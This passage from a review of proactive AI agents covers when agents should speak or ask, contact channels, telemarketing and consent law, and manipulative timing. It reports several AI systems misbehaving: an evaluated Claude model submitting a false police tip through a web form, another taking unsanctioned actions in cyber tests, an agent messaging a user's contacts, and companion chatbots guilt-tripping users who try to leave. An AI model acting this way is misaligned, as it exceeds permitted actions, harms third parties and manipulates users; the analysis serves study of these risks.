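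In one variant of the researchers' agent, a language model decided directly whether to speak, without a careful gate. It made about 15 unprompted remarks a minute, and more than 60 per cent of them were repeats. Because it talked so much, it gave more of the necessary guidance in time than the selective version did, so it would have scored higher on a test that measured only timely help.

### Does the gate need a language model?

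When a language model decides whether to contact someone, it has to run for every check, even when it decides not to. One published desktop assistant checks every 15 seconds, or 240 times an hour. In *Do Proactive Agents Need an LLM to Decide When to Act?*, Liu, Zhang and colleagues (2026) tested a much smaller model for this decision. It has 1.16 million trainable parameters (the adjustable numbers in a model), while language models have hundreds of millions or more. It also uses an existing text encoder with 109 million parameters, which the researchers left unchanged.

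The gate represents a person's computer activity as a network. Each event, such as an edit or a web visit, connects to the files, programs and pages it involves, so ten edits to one script all connect to that script. For every event, the gate estimates the probability that help is welcome and ranks the items the help should be about. If the probability is at least 0.5, a language model receives the ranked list and writes a suggestion.

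The researchers compared nine kinds of gate trained on the same released data. Their main score is the chance that a gate ranks a moment that needs help above one that doesn't, so guessing scores 0.5. The small gate scored 0.738 and took 11 milliseconds per event. The best language-model gate, a version of Qwen3 with 0.6 billion parameters, scored 0.668 and took 40 milliseconds. The small gate took 14 milliseconds on a laptop, so an assistant could monitor activity without sending every event to a company's servers.

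Both gates were weaker at detecting when to stay silent. The small gate scored 0.639 at distinguishing moments when every suggestion was unwelcome from other moments, and the best language-model gate, an 8-billion-parameter Qwen3, scored 0.597.

Putting the small gate in front of the language models improved suggestions from all 14, raising the F1 score by an average of 16.7 points. The gate helped mostly by giving the models relevant items to write about, and little of the gain came from better timing. When Liu and colleagues removed the gate's yes-or-no decision but kept its list of items, the score fell by only 3.2 points. It fell by 8.6 points when they replaced the list with random items.

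The test shows that a small model can replace a small language model as the gate for desktop activity, at a fraction of the cost. It is weaker evidence about the strongest models, because the researchers did not try any of them as a separate gate. Of the 14 models, GPT-5.4 gained the least, 3.1 points.

### When to stop and ask

An agent in the middle of a long task may also need to decide when to ask its owner a question. Waiting can be a mistake here, even though PITCH suggests that patience is the skill agents lack. *Ask Early, Ask Late, Ask Right* (Gulati, Gupta and colleagues, 2026) measured how much an answer was worth at different points in tasks that had incomplete instructions and took an agent hundreds of steps.

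How long an answer stayed useful depended on what information the agent lacked. For an agent preparing a sales report, a question about the goal might be whether to compare sales with last year or with the budget, while a question about an input might be which file holds the March figures. Answers about the goal lost almost all their usefulness once the agent had done 10 per cent of the work. Answers about inputs stayed useful until about halfway. After the midpoint, asking either kind of question led to worse results than never asking, probably because the agent had already built too much on its own assumption.

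The pattern was similar across models that attempted the same tasks (correlations of 0.78 to 0.87), but less so across all four models tested (0.34 to 0.67). The best time to ask therefore seems to depend more on the task than on the model.

These figures measure the agent's success but not how much the interruption disrupts the owner. For questions about the goal, the most useful time to ask is often also the least disruptive, because an owner who has just handed over a task is still thinking about it. If an input is missing, the agent has some time to wait for a pause in the owner's work. Requests for permission are different because they are meant to protect the owner, so an agent about to spend money should ask even at the last step.

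### Clock time, elapsed time and time zones

A language model has access to the current time only if the surrounding software puts it in the prompt or lets the model look it up, and even then the model can make mistakes in using it. The evidence on this is limited and comes mostly from tests designed for other purposes.

In ProEvent, Qwen3 with 32 billion parameters sometimes turned weekdays into the wrong dates. In one case, the prompt gave the current date as 15 December 2025 and said a fitness class was on Thursday, but the model entered the class for 19 December, a Friday. GPT-5.1 made no such errors in the same analysis. Li and colleagues suggest giving weaker models a calendar tool.

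Estimating how long something will take was harder. Andrist and colleagues asked models at the start of a step how many seconds it would need, then let them speak at that time without looking again. The results were so poor that they left them out of the main comparison. The steps lasted from 3 seconds to nearly 8 minutes, so a single guess could be badly wrong.

Over longer periods, an agent has to remember to check for changes unprompted if it is to find them in time. *VibeLifeBench* (2026) covers several simulated weeks and includes 1,483 changes that no message announces, such as a change to a booking that the agent made days earlier.

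Models also misjudge how people space their requests for help. Tang and colleagues gave a language model real moments from people's working days, in order, and had it decide at each one whether to consult an AI assistant. People consulted the assistant in bursts separated by long gaps, while the model spread its requests much more evenly. On a scale from −1 to 1, where higher means more clustered, people scored 0.787 and the model 0.166. A language model that plays the owner, as in Pare-Bench, may therefore act as if it wants help at times when a real person would not.

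No score in PITCH, ProAgentBench, ProEvent or Pare-Bench depends on whether the agent knows its recipient's local time, so an agent that mixed up time zones could do well on all four. Ordinary software converts time zones reliably, so developers don't have to rely on the model for this.

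## Which channel and which hours may an agent use?

Ordinary software can work out a person's local time, but whether an agent may phone them at 23:00, text them or tag them in a shared document depends on the law and on what they have agreed to. Some of the people an agent contacts have never agreed to anything. Lawmakers wrote most of the relevant rules for telemarketers and debt collectors, so the rules fit a personal assistant badly.

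### How the channels differ

| Channel | How hard to ignore | Who else may see it | Record it leaves | How the recipient stops it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Push notification | Easy to swipe away, though the sound still distracts | Anyone near the phone | Usually none after the person clears it | In the phone's settings, without asking the sender |
| Text | Harder, since most people leave text alerts on | Anyone near the phone | Stays on both phones | Block the number, or reply "stop" to a company |
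| Email | Easy | The employer, for a work inbox | Lasting and searchable | Filter, spam button or unsubscribe link |
| Direct message | Hard at work, where people expect an answer | The employer, for a work account | Stays in the app | Mute or block, if the workplace allows it |
| Group chat | Easy, because somebody else may answer | Every member, sometimes including later ones | Stays in the chat | Ask whoever runs the group to remove the agent |
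| Phone call | Hardest | People within earshot | A log entry, unless someone records the call | Hang up or block the number |

Recipients have the most control over push notifications and the least over group chats, where muting the chat to silence the agent also hides messages from friends or colleagues. Blocking an assistant's phone calls can have a similar side effect. *Meta brings Pixel-like Call for Me features to Muse for $20/month* (Keverenge, 2026) reports that Google's Gemini uses its owner's number when it phones businesses, so a shop that blocks the assistant also blocks the customer.

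The two sides of a call may also keep different records. According to an internal Meta post quoted in *Meta Tests Muse AI Agent Calls That Are Actually Made By Humans* (Koebler, 2026), Muse gives its owner a transcript and a summary of each call. The restaurant that receives the call presumably gets neither.

A more intrusive channel does not necessarily work better. A 2013 Cochrane review by Gurol-Urganci and colleagues examined trials of reminders for medical appointments. Patients kept 67.8 per cent of appointments without a reminder, 78.6 per cent after a text and 80.3 per cent after a phone call. Those percentages combine different trials, but in the three trials that compared texts with calls directly, with about 2,500 patients, the two worked equally well to within a few percentage points.

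As with bills, people usually want to deal with their appointments and only have to remember them. The channel seems to matter more when the sender is trying to persuade. In an experiment with nearly 30,000 voters in New Haven, published in 2000, Gerber and Green found that a visit at the door raised turnout substantially, a letter raised it slightly, and a call from a commercial phone bank did not raise it. The studies counted appointments and votes, and did not measure how much each contact disturbed people.

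If a text and a call work equally well, the text is better because it interrupts less. Suppose the reminder about the bill is worth 10.50 dollars, as before, and that interrupting the owner with a text is as bad as losing 2 dollars, and with a call, 4 dollars. If the owner is sure to notice either, the net benefit is 8.50 dollars for the text and 6.50 for the call. If there is only an even chance that the owner reads the text before the deadline, its net benefit falls to 3.25 dollars, and the call is better. An assistant therefore has reason to phone mainly when time is short and earlier, quieter messages have gone unread.

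### An agent that could message a whole workplace

In *Working with Agentic 'Teammates'*, Qadri, Denton and colleagues (2026) studied an agent that could use several of these channels without being asked. Team Agent, built at Google, worked in more than 20 teams over five months and produced over 11,000 responses. It could post in team chats, comment on documents, file bug reports, propose meetings and send direct messages. Every team member signed a consent form before the agent joined.

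In June and July 2026, researchers who had not built the agent interviewed 17 people from 11 teams. They deliberately chose some people who had a good opinion of the agent and some who had a bad one, so the interviews show what kinds of trouble can arise but not how common each kind is. The interviewers worked for the same company as the developers.

A team could list the members who had agreed to receive private messages, and the agent could start a direct message only with people on that list. Even so, one interviewee complained, "I don't remember anyone on the team saying we accept being DM'd by it." Qadri and colleagues attribute this to how administrators explained and set up the list. The software worked as designed, but an administrator's record of consent did not ensure that people knew what they had agreed to.

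Some of the private messages were about people's tone. After one employee made a sarcastic joke in a team chat, the agent messaged them privately to object to the joke's language and mood. A considerate manager would also criticize someone in private, but the message still "freaked" out one of the employee's colleagues. Another interviewee felt they had to be "super positive all the time" in case the agent complained. Some people moved to chats that the agent could not read, partly to discuss sensitive matters such as hiring. Private messages like these show people that the agent has been reading their chats, unlike replies from a public bot that only answers questions.

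The agent also contacted people without sending them a direct message. It tagged one team's vice-president in 16 bugs, although executives do not normally handle individual bugs. Another time, it left so many comments on shared documents that developers arrived the next morning to find many alerts. Most of the comments were wrong, because the agent had mistaken successive versions of a document for contradictions. One interviewee said it "stole time away from a lot of developers that morning". A limit on direct messages would have prevented neither case, so a contact budget has to count tags, comments and anything else that causes an alert.

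One interviewee said that when the agent reacted with an emoji to a request for help in a group chat, colleagues assumed somebody was dealing with it and did not answer. The interviewee called this a "bystander effect". Proposing a meeting also caused a problem, because two people who wanted to keep talking in the chat then had to turn down a meeting with each other. The measures of interruption used in earlier experiments cover neither problem, since the emoji disturbed hardly anyone.

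Other people valued the same initiative. One called the agent a "lifesaver". When two people were dominating a channel with 1,500 members, the agent suggested that they move to a side thread, and an interviewee thought it "acted very nicely". It privately told another employee that their work had drifted from the team's plan, and the employee welcomed the message. When one employee's tech lead asked it for a good design document, it found one that the employee had posted a month earlier and everyone had overlooked. One interviewee wanted it to remind colleagues about unfinished tasks, and another wanted it to challenge people more.

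Several interviewees thought that an agent should earn the right to act on its own initiative. One compared it to a new employee who gets easy tasks first, and another said, "It hasn't earned its space, it has asserted its space." Some teams therefore restricted the agent to low-stakes work inside their own chats. Qadri and colleagues recommend that developers start an agent with narrow permissions and widen them as it proves reliable.

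Judging how far to trust an agent is harder than with a person, because the agent in the study had uneven skills. It once found a fault in a way that one interviewee thought no human would have tried, but it misread jokes and debates. A team that trusts an agent because it finds bugs well has little evidence about whether it knows when to message a vice-president. Making an agent earn permission separately for each channel would avoid that mistake, though the study did not test this.

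The interviewees also had trouble telling whether the agent had accepted a limit. One said the agent answered "Sure" when asked to respond less, but they had no idea where it had stored the instruction. When an engineering lead told it to stop talking in a team channel, it sent the lead a private message asking for such feedback in private, which impressed a colleague.

A small experiment is consistent with the complaints. In *The New Social Image*, Ghosh, Hassenzahl and Sadeghian (2026) showed 50 people videos of a team meeting that included an AI system. Participants generally reported more ownership of the work and more job satisfaction when the system was less proactive, but they were imagining the job and had not worked with the system.

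### People who never chose the agent

Employees at Google could remove Team Agent from a chat, but a restaurant cannot change the settings of a customer's assistant. Since November 2026, any subscriber paying at least 20 dollars a month has been able to have Muse phone businesses in the United States. Keverenge writes that Muse can call restaurants, insurers and cable companies, among others, for tasks such as reservations and customer service. Grok Bot also calls private individuals if they have consented, and Google is exploring calls to friends and family.

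Businesses publish their numbers because they want calls, so a booking request at 15:00 is little trouble for them. But assistants could increase the number of calls. Somebody who would phone three restaurants before settling for one might let an assistant phone twenty, because the extra calls take almost no effort. Owen (2026), citing TechCrunch, writes in *What Muse's paid-only AI phone calls mean for you* that many businesses already hang up on AI callers.

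When an owner asks an agent to make a call, a person may make it instead. Koebler found in September 2026 that Meta was testing a version of Muse that could hand a call to a trained person in a call centre. One employee who tried it learned only afterwards that a human had made the call, and worried about the information they had shared. It is unclear how often Meta does this. An owner choosing between a call and an email may therefore not know who will hear the request, which matters if it concerns a doctor's appointment.

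Personal contacts are more exposed than businesses. Bloomberg reported in February 2026 that a software engineer had given OpenClaw access to his iMessage account, and that it then sent more than 500 messages to him and his wife. It also wrote to other people in his contacts, who had given their numbers to him and not to his assistant. OpenClaw later added a rule that a scheduled check goes only to an address identified as the owner's. This would prevent one way such an accident could happen, but it would not stop an agent that can write to anyone in the address book while carrying out a task.

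An agent can also reach people through a web form. On 18 July 2026, Claude Haiku 4.5, one of Anthropic's smaller models, filled in the tip form on a Philadelphia police website about unsolved murders. Fortune's *Anthropic's Claude AI submits a false tip* (2026) reports that Anthropic had set the model to invent and carry out example tasks on randomly selected web pages. The tip mentioned "someone matching the description", but the page contained no description, according to Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Says Its Claude Model Sent Philadelphia Police a False Homicide Tip* (2026).

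The website's records marked the tip as spam, and it never reached the police. The police learned of it from Anthropic on 7 October, 81 days after the model sent it. They called the delay in detecting and reporting it "unacceptable".

Anthropic had told the model never to log in, create accounts, enter personal data, buy anything or submit anything destructive, but its instructions "did not rule out form submissions", according to the company's report as quoted by Bot Mutiny. A list of forbidden actions covers only the channels its writer thought of, whereas a list of permitted recipients would have excluded the police even if nobody had foreseen the form. Anthropic's *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (2026) describes the effects of this and similar cases as minimal.

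Nobody had asked Haiku to act as a personal assistant, so the case is weak evidence of how often assistants contact strangers. But it shows that a model may treat a form as a task to complete and not as a message that somebody will read. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) reports more serious behaviour in cybersecurity tests by the UK AI Security Institute, where Claude Mythos 5 took unsanctioned actions affecting real people or organisations in nine of 43 runs.

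### Sales calls at night in the United States

Federal rules in the United States allow telephone solicitations to homes only between 08:00 and 21:00 in the recipient's local time. The rules are based on the Telephone Consumer Protection Act (TCPA) of 1991, which the Federal Communications Commission (FCC) interprets and which lets recipients sue. The FCC defines a solicitation as a call or message that encourages someone to buy, rent or invest in something. The definition excludes messages to people who have given permission and to a company's existing customers.

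Some states are stricter. Florida bans sales calls after 20:00 and allows no more than three in 24 hours on the same subject. A sender therefore needs to know where the recipient is. A mobile number's area code is a poor guide because people keep their numbers when they move.

These limits rarely restrict a personal assistant. An assistant that reminds its owner about a bill is not selling anything. One that offers to order Halloween costumes, as in the sample message from Muse's launch, comes closer to selling, but its owner has probably given permission during setup. The limits would most clearly apply to an assistant that phones strangers to sell its owner's old car, because it would be encouraging a purchase. The owner could not safely let it call at 22:00.

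Companies still dispute how the hours apply to texts. Since late 2024, plaintiffs have brought many class actions over marketing texts that arrived too early or too late, often against shops whose customers had signed up for messages. In March 2025, a group of online retailers asked the FCC to declare that the hours do not cover people who have consented. In June 2025, the Supreme Court held in *McLaughlin Chiropractic v. McKesson* that federal trial courts need not follow the FCC's reading of the Act. Trial courts have since disagreed about whether a text counts as a call under one of the Act's main provisions.

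### Artificial voices and consent

Another part of the same Act applies at any hour. It bans calls with an "artificial or prerecorded voice" to mobile phones without the recipient's prior consent, except in emergencies. The FCC decided unanimously that AI-generated voices are artificial in this sense. The ruling took effect on 2 February 2024, according to Mintz's *Telephone and Texting Compliance News Regulatory Update* (2024), a law firm's newsletter. Consumer Finance Monitor's *TCPA Unsolicited Robocall Ban Now Includes AI-Generated Voices* (2024) explains that businesses now need prior consent for automated telemarketing calls with AI voices.

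The statute applies to "any person" who makes such a call, not only to businesses, and it covers calls to mobile phones whatever their purpose. A personal assistant that phones its owner's sister on her mobile with a synthetic voice needs her consent, even to ask about lunch. Recipients can claim 500 dollars per call, and up to 1,500 if the caller broke the law knowingly. The caller must also say at the start who is responsible for the call.

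Ordinary business landlines fall outside the ban, so Muse can normally phone a restaurant without asking first. The ban does protect a hairdresser or plumber whose only number is a mobile, and an assistant may not be able to tell a mobile number from a landline. If Meta passes the call to a person in a call centre, the voice is no longer artificial, so the same request to the same hairdresser could be lawful or unlawful depending on whether a person or the AI speaks. The owner and the hairdresser may not know which it is. Muse's restriction to businesses and Grok Bot's consent requirement for individuals both roughly match the legal distinction.

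The Act does not settle whether the owner or the assistant's maker has made the call. In 2015 the FCC considered apps that text people in a user's address book. It decided that one app, Glide, was the sender because it messaged contacts automatically and gave the user little control. But it treated users of another app, TextMe, as the senders because they chose the contacts and pressed the button. By that reasoning, someone who tells an assistant to call their sister now has made the call. If the assistant decides whom to call and when, its maker looks more like the sender. Since the Supreme Court's decision, a court could reject this reasoning as well as the ruling on AI voices.

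The ban on artificial voices does not cover texts, because they contain no voice. Texts would need consent if the sender used an automatic dialling system, but in 2021 the Supreme Court limited that term to equipment that uses a random or sequential number generator. An assistant that picks the sister from an address book does not use one, so it can text her without consent, but it would need her consent to phone her with a synthetic voice.

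People can withdraw their consent by "any reasonable method" under a 2024 FCC rule quoted in Kelley Drye's *Important Robocall Regulatory Updates*, so a reply such as "leave me alone" should count even without the word "stop". Another part of the rule would make one request end all later robocalls and robotexts from the same caller, even on unrelated matters, but the FCC has postponed that part until 31 January 2027, according to Orrick's *FCC extends robocall consent revocation rule waiver to January 2027* (2026).

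The delay reflects a real difficulty. A customer who replies "stop" to a bank's offer of a new card may still want to hear that a payment is due, but under the postponed rule that reply could stop the reminder too. The FCC has asked whether it should replace the rule with something that gives people more tailored control, according to Consumer Financial Services Law Monitor's *FCC Further Extends Effective Date for TCPA Revoke All Rule* (2026). In January 2025 a federal appeals court struck down a separate FCC rule that added restrictions to what counts as consent, as NCLC's consumer-law review *Top Six TCPA/Robocall Developments 2024-2025* describes.

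### The rule for debt collectors

The most detailed American rule about contact, the Consumer Financial Protection Bureau's Regulation F, applies only to debt collectors. It has been in force since November 2021 and limits the hours, frequency and channels of contact.

A collector that phones more than seven times in seven days about one debt is presumed to be harassing the person. The same applies if it phones again within seven days of a conversation about that debt. The collector can still argue that an eighth call was justified, and a consumer can argue that five calls were harassment. Texts and emails do not count towards the seven, but sending too many can still break the general ban on harassment.

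A debt collector must treat hours before 08:00 and after 21:00 at the consumer's location as inconvenient unless it knows otherwise. It must also avoid any other time that it knows or should know is inconvenient, so someone who works nights can change the permitted hours by telling the collector. A text or email counts as contact when the collector sends it, not when the person reads it.

A collector must generally stop using a channel if the person asks it to. Every email and text must include a simple way to opt out of further messages to that address or number. The collector may not normally discuss the debt with relatives other than a spouse, so it could not ask the sister to pay.

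Regulation F mostly covers firms that collect debts for others. It usually does not cover a company collecting its own bills under its own name, and it does not cover a personal assistant working for the debtor at all. Yet it is closer than telemarketing law to what an assistant's owner would want, because it covers messages other than advertising and takes into account what people have said about their schedules. A developer could copy most of it into an assistant's settings.

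### Notifications to minors at night

California and New York have tried to keep social media from notifying children at night. California's 2024 law, SB 976, bars notifications to minors without a parent's consent between midnight and 06:00, and during school hours on weekdays from September to May. A federal judge blocked these limits on 31 December 2024, in a case brought by NetChoice, a trade association of technology companies. He objected partly because a sports app could still message a child at hours when a social network could not. In September 2025 an appeals court left most of the rest of the law standing.

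New York's SAFE for Kids Act, also from 2024, bars notifications about an addictive feed between midnight and 06:00 without a parent's consent. It takes effect 180 days after the state's attorney general issues final rules. Her office published draft rules in September 2025. The Act sets the hours in Eastern time, while California's law uses the child's local time, so a New York child on holiday in Los Angeles would be protected from 21:00 to 03:00 local time under the New York law.

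Both laws apply to services built around feeds that choose posts using data about the user. A personal assistant without such a feed is not covered, even if it messages a 14-year-old at 02:00 on a school night. One way to fix this would be a rule that covers every app at night, which would also address the judge's objection that the Californian law singles out social media. The rule would need exceptions for messages that a child needs, such as one about a cancelled lift home.

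### Consent in Europe

European Union law sets no common hours for contact, but the ePrivacy Directive of 2002 requires companies to get consent before sending direct marketing by email, text or automated calls with no human caller. A company can advertise its own similar products to existing customers without this consent if it lets them object to every message. National laws add further limits. France has restricted sales calls to 10:00–13:00 and 14:00–20:00 on weekdays since 2023, and has required consent for them since August 2026. The EU's directive on unfair commercial practices also bans persistent and unwanted solicitations by phone, email or other remote media.

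A reminder that a bill is due is not marketing, so neither the company nor the assistant needs marketing consent to send one. An unrequested offer to order costumes may well be direct marketing, because the EU's Court of Justice considers whether a message has a commercial purpose and whether it reaches a consumer directly and individually. The exception for existing customers would not apply if the costumes came from another shop. The assistant's maker would then need the user's consent, and a user who agreed to be told about price drops may not have agreed to advertisements.

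Data-protection law gives some protection to people in the owner's address book. It exempts purely personal use, which probably covers an owner who has an assistant text their sister, but the company that runs the assistant is not exempt and needs a legal basis for handling her number. Since August 2026, the EU's AI Act has also required providers to design their systems so that people know they are dealing with an AI, unless it is obvious. This helps a restaurant decide whether to continue a call, but it does not limit when an agent may call.

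### The bill under these rules

In the United States, the legal results of contacting someone about the same bill differ greatly depending on who makes contact and how. The table covers cases where nobody has given special permission.

| Contact | Rule | Result |
|---|---|---|
| The company texts its customer at 02:00 that the bill is due | Telemarketing hours | Allowed, since the text sells nothing |
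| The company texts the same customer an offer at 02:00 | Telemarketing hours | Disputed, since the recipient is an existing customer |
| A debt collector phones for the eighth time in a week | Regulation F | Presumed to be harassment |
| The assistant sends its owner a push notification at 02:00 | None | Allowed |
| The assistant phones the owner's sister on her mobile at 15:00 with an AI voice | Ban on artificial voices | Unlawful |
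| The assistant texts the sister at 02:00 | None | Allowed, unless repeated texts amount to harassment under state law |

In the last two rows, federal law bars the mid-afternoon call but permits the text in the middle of the night, though most people would prefer the call. In both cases the assistant is asking the sister for a favour that benefits only the owner, and no rule limits how often it may ask.

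The rules also don't cover messages that are too easy to miss. A company that earns money from late fees can send its reminder to an email address the customer rarely opens, a few hours before the deadline. The reminder isn't a call or a sales message and doesn't arrive at night, so the company breaks none of these rules.

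## When does the choice of moment exploit a person under stress?

Rules about calling hours don't account for the state of the person who answers. A lender can phone at 16:00, well within the permitted hours, and reach someone who lost their job an hour earlier, and the call may succeed because of that bad news.

Teachers of rhetoric in ancient Greece used the word *kairos* for the moment when an appeal is most likely to work. In *Persuasive Technology* (2003), the Stanford behaviour scientist B. J. Fogg applied the idea to computers. He expected networked and mobile devices to make it possible to persuade people at the right time and place. A shop could make an offer when people had a need and could act on it, and a car could promote safe driving during a drive. Fogg told Stanford News (2007) that phones suit this purpose because people carry them all the time.

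In a model that Fogg published in 2009, people act only when motivation, ability and a trigger coincide. This helps designers choose when to send a message. But the model does not distinguish between people who want a loan because they need one and people who want one because they are frightened, and the ethical dispute is mostly about that difference.

### Two arguments against exploiting the moment

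Calo (2014), in *Digital Market Manipulation*, begins with a marketing study that claimed women feel less attractive on Monday mornings. It advised companies to sell beauty products at these "prime vulnerability moments". Calo, a law professor, builds on a theory from 1999 that companies profit from predictable errors, such as reading a price of 9.99 dollars as closer to 9 than to 10. His argument has five steps:

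1. People sometimes act against their own interests, and when they do so depends on the person and the circumstances.
2. A company that deals with customers through their devices can learn when a particular customer is likely to do this, and can reach them at that time.
3. The company has a reason to do so, because it profits from the gap between what the customer does then and what would serve them best. Competitors with more scruples may lose business.
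4. A consumer is autonomous when they can act in their own interest, and the law should care when they can't.
5. The law may therefore intervene when a company uses personal knowledge systematically and its interests clearly diverge from the customer's.

Calo imagines a doughnut shop that texts a dieter when they are least able to resist, and a florist who raises the price for a customer who has just fought with her spouse. He also suggests a company could count the decisions a person makes on their phone and approach that person when they are most depleted.

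The last example relies on research that treats willpower as a resource that runs down with use. That research has not held up well. In 2016, Hagger and colleagues repeated a standard experiment in 23 laboratories and found almost no effect. But the argument requires only that people choose worse in some states, and there is better evidence that acute stress is one of them. A meta-analysis by Shields and colleagues, also from 2016, found that stress impairs working memory and flexible thinking, though this does not prove that a stressed person will accept a worse loan.

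Susser, Roessler and Nissenbaum (2019), in *Online Manipulation*, object for a different reason. They assume that a choice is a person's own if the person can recognise and endorse the reasons behind it. People can't take an influence into account if they don't know about it, so a hidden influence takes part of the decision away from them, even if the result is good for them. Susser and colleagues call this manipulation, and distinguish it from persuasion, which offers reasons or incentives openly, and from coercion, which leaves a person only one acceptable option. They worry more about manipulation that exploits a weakness and targets an individual, and they mention notifications sent at "optimal moments" as one way to do this.

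The two arguments can lead to opposite conclusions. Suppose an assistant learns that its owner pays bills fastest when anxious, and starts sending reminders just after the owner has read bad news. The owner avoids late fees, so the assistant's purpose does not conflict with the owner's interests, and Calo's principle gives no reason to intervene. Susser and colleagues would call it manipulation, since the owner believes the reminder came only because a bill was due.

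A lender might write, "We are contacting you because your account has just gone overdrawn." The lender is open about why it chose this moment, so Susser and colleagues would probably not call the message manipulation. Calo could still object if the lender profits from a decision that the customer would not make when less stressed. Explaining the timing is therefore not enough to protect people, because they must judge the explanation in the same state that made them a good target.

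Susser and colleagues also require that somebody intends the influence to be hidden. Their definition does not clearly cover a system that maximises accepted loans and learns, without anyone at the lender knowing, that people accept most often just after a shop has declined their card. However, because it is hard to prove what effect an influence had on a particular person, they concentrate on manipulative practices, meaning strategies that a reasonable person should expect to result in manipulation. That standard would count against a lender letting such a system choose when to contact people without ever checking which moments it chooses.

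### The Facebook document

According to Susser and colleagues, *The Australian* reported in May 2017, citing a leaked Facebook document, that the company could monitor posts, pictures and other activity in real time to work out when people as young as 14 felt "stressed", "defeated" or "useless". Advertisers could then reach them at those moments.

Facebook's *Comments on Research and Ad Targeting* (2017) called the article's premise misleading. The company said it did not offer tools to target people by emotional state, and that an Australian researcher had done the analysis to help marketers understand how people express themselves. It added that the data were anonymous and aggregated and that nobody had used them to target ads. But it acknowledged that an advertiser had received the research, which had not gone through the company's usual review. Mumbrella's *Facebook rejects claims it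 targets 'insecure' teens* reported that Facebook also admitted the document existed.

The dispute resumed in 2025, when Sarah Wynn-Williams, a former Facebook executive, testified to a US Senate subcommittee. Business & Human Rights Resource Centre's *Meta allegedly targeted ads at teens based on their emotional state* quotes her as saying that the company could identify when teenagers felt worthless and shared this with advertisers. She suggested that an advertiser might see a good time to make an offer when a teenager deletes a selfie. In *Questions for the Record for Sarah Wynn-Williams*, Wynn-Williams (2025) added that emotional targeting was widespread throughout her years at the company. The Centre also reports that Meta called her testimony "divorced from reality and riddled with false claims".

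Susser and colleagues consider the practice described in the document "manipulative beyond any doubt". For them, the only open question is whether Facebook engaged in it. The document and Facebook's reply are good evidence that the company had analysed young people's emotions with marketers in mind. Wynn-Williams's testimony is evidence that it also sold access to them, but she doesn't name a campaign, and the patent application she cites shows only that the company had thought about inferring emotional stability. None of these sources measures whether the practice changed what teenagers bought or felt.

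Facebook's point about aggregated data does not rule out exploitation either. The Monday-morning study described women in general, and a company could still use it to choose an hour for selling make-up.

### Apps that make it hard to say goodbye

*Emotional Manipulation by AI Companions* (De Freitas, Oğuz-Uğuralp and Kaan-Uğuralp, 2025) provides experimental evidence about a different moment, when someone tries to leave. It studied chatbots that people use for friendship, romance or emotional support. In three sets of real conversations, between 11.5 and 23.2 per cent included a goodbye. In the longest conversations, the share was more than half, so the most engaged users are also the most likely to announce that they are leaving.

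The researchers then tested six companion apps. In 200 conversations per app, GPT-4o played the user, exchanged four messages with a chatbot and said goodbye. Two of the researchers judged whether each reply to the goodbye was emotionally manipulative, for example by making the user feel guilty or ignoring the goodbye. The share judged manipulative was 59 per cent on PolyBuzz, 57 per cent on Talkie, 31 per cent on Replika, 26.5 per cent on Character.ai and 13.5 per cent on Chai. Flourish, a well-being app run by a public benefit corporation, produced none. The paper's headline figure of 37 per cent leaves out Flourish, and the average for all six apps is 31 per cent.

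This does not show that the companies designed the replies. Several of the apps host characters that users created, and a character's clinginess may come from its script or from fiction in the model's training data. But most of the companies earn money from advertising or subscriptions, so they have little reason to remove behavior that keeps people chatting.

To test whether the tactics work, De Freitas and colleagues had 1,161 adults chat with a companion for 15 minutes, say goodbye and receive one of six replies. Participants could then leave or continue for up to ten minutes. In a separate experiment, 1,137 other people read a similar exchange and rated how likely they would be to stop using a companion app like this one.

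| Reply to the goodbye | Messages sent afterwards | Seconds stayed | Intention to stop using the app (0–100) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Neutral farewell | 0.23 | 16 | 46 |
| Complains that the user is leaving already | 0.98 | 43 | 48 |
| Says it exists only for the user | 0.93 | 42 | 70 |
| Demands an answer | 1.46 | 55 | 60 |
| "Grabs" the user's arm | 1.59 | 63 | 74 |
| Hints that it has one more thing to say | 3.60 | 98 | 43 |

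The hint was by far the most effective reply. Readers rated it as more manipulative than a neutral farewell, but it made them no more likely to intend to quit. The risk of losing annoyed customers may therefore discourage a company from using the cruder tactics but not the hint. In a further experiment, the hint worked equally well after five and fifteen minutes of conversation. It raised people's curiosity but not their enjoyment.

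Some of the effect comes from ordinary politeness. "I want to say one more thing" invites the answer "What is it?", which counts as engagement in the experiment. In a sample of people who kept writing after any of the five manipulative replies, 43 per cent answered politely and 75 per cent repeated that they wanted to leave. The experiment shows that a well-timed reply can keep people chatting after they say they want to leave, for at most about 80 extra seconds on average. It did not measure loneliness, sleep, spending or any other harm, and the participants had only just started using the chatbot.

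Susser and colleagues describe how Uber also sent drivers notifications as they tried to log out, such as one telling a driver they were 10 dollars short of earning 330. They consider Uber a complicated case because some of its methods don't involve concealment.

A chatbot that can message first can choose a moment other than the user's goodbye. In July 2025, Business Insider reported on leaked guidelines for contractors who were training Meta's customisable chatbots to follow up on earlier conversations unprompted, partly to bring users back. Meta said that a bot would do this only if the person had sent it at least five messages in the previous 14 days, and would stop if its first follow-up went unanswered. The guidelines are evidence of what Meta wanted the messages to achieve, but not of how they affected users.

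### A trial that measured harm

Gambling companies send customers offers by email, text and push notification. In 2025, Philip Newall of the University of Bristol and colleagues reported an experiment with more than 200 Australians who bet on sports or races. They randomly assigned some of the bettors to opt out of this direct marketing and compared the groups over two weeks. People who kept receiving the messages placed 23 per cent more bets, spent 39 per cent more and reported 67 per cent more short-term harms from gambling.

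This is stronger evidence of harm than the Facebook document or the goodbye experiments, because random assignment rules out heavier gamblers attracting more marketing as the explanation. But the participants reported their own betting and knew whether they had opted out, and being asked to opt out may have encouraged some of them to bet less. The trial also removed all the messages at once, so it can't show how much of the harm came from their timing. Measuring that would require sending the same offers at vulnerable and ordinary moments, which would be hard to justify with people who gamble.

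### The same signal used to help

Researchers have tried to use signs of stress to support people. Sense2Stop, whose protocol Battalio and colleagues published in 2021, is a micro-randomised trial designed for 75 smokers trying to quit. They wear sensors on the chest and wrists for four days before the attempt and ten days after it, and a phone uses the readings to classify each period as probably stressed or probably not. The app suggests a stress-management exercise about three times a day, in both kinds of period, so the researchers can test whether suggestions made during stress do more to reduce stress and smoking over the next two hours.

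Kor, Tsang and colleagues (2026), in *Developing and Testing a Brief Mindfulness Just-in-Time Adaptive Intervention to Reduce Stress*, tested an app with 120 people in Hong Kong who were caring for relatives with dementia. All of them reported at least moderate stress, but the app did not measure stress to decide when to contact them. Its models used the time, day, phone battery and location to predict whether the person would start an exercise within ten minutes. The researchers chose this approach because acute stress makes it harder to concentrate on the exercise.

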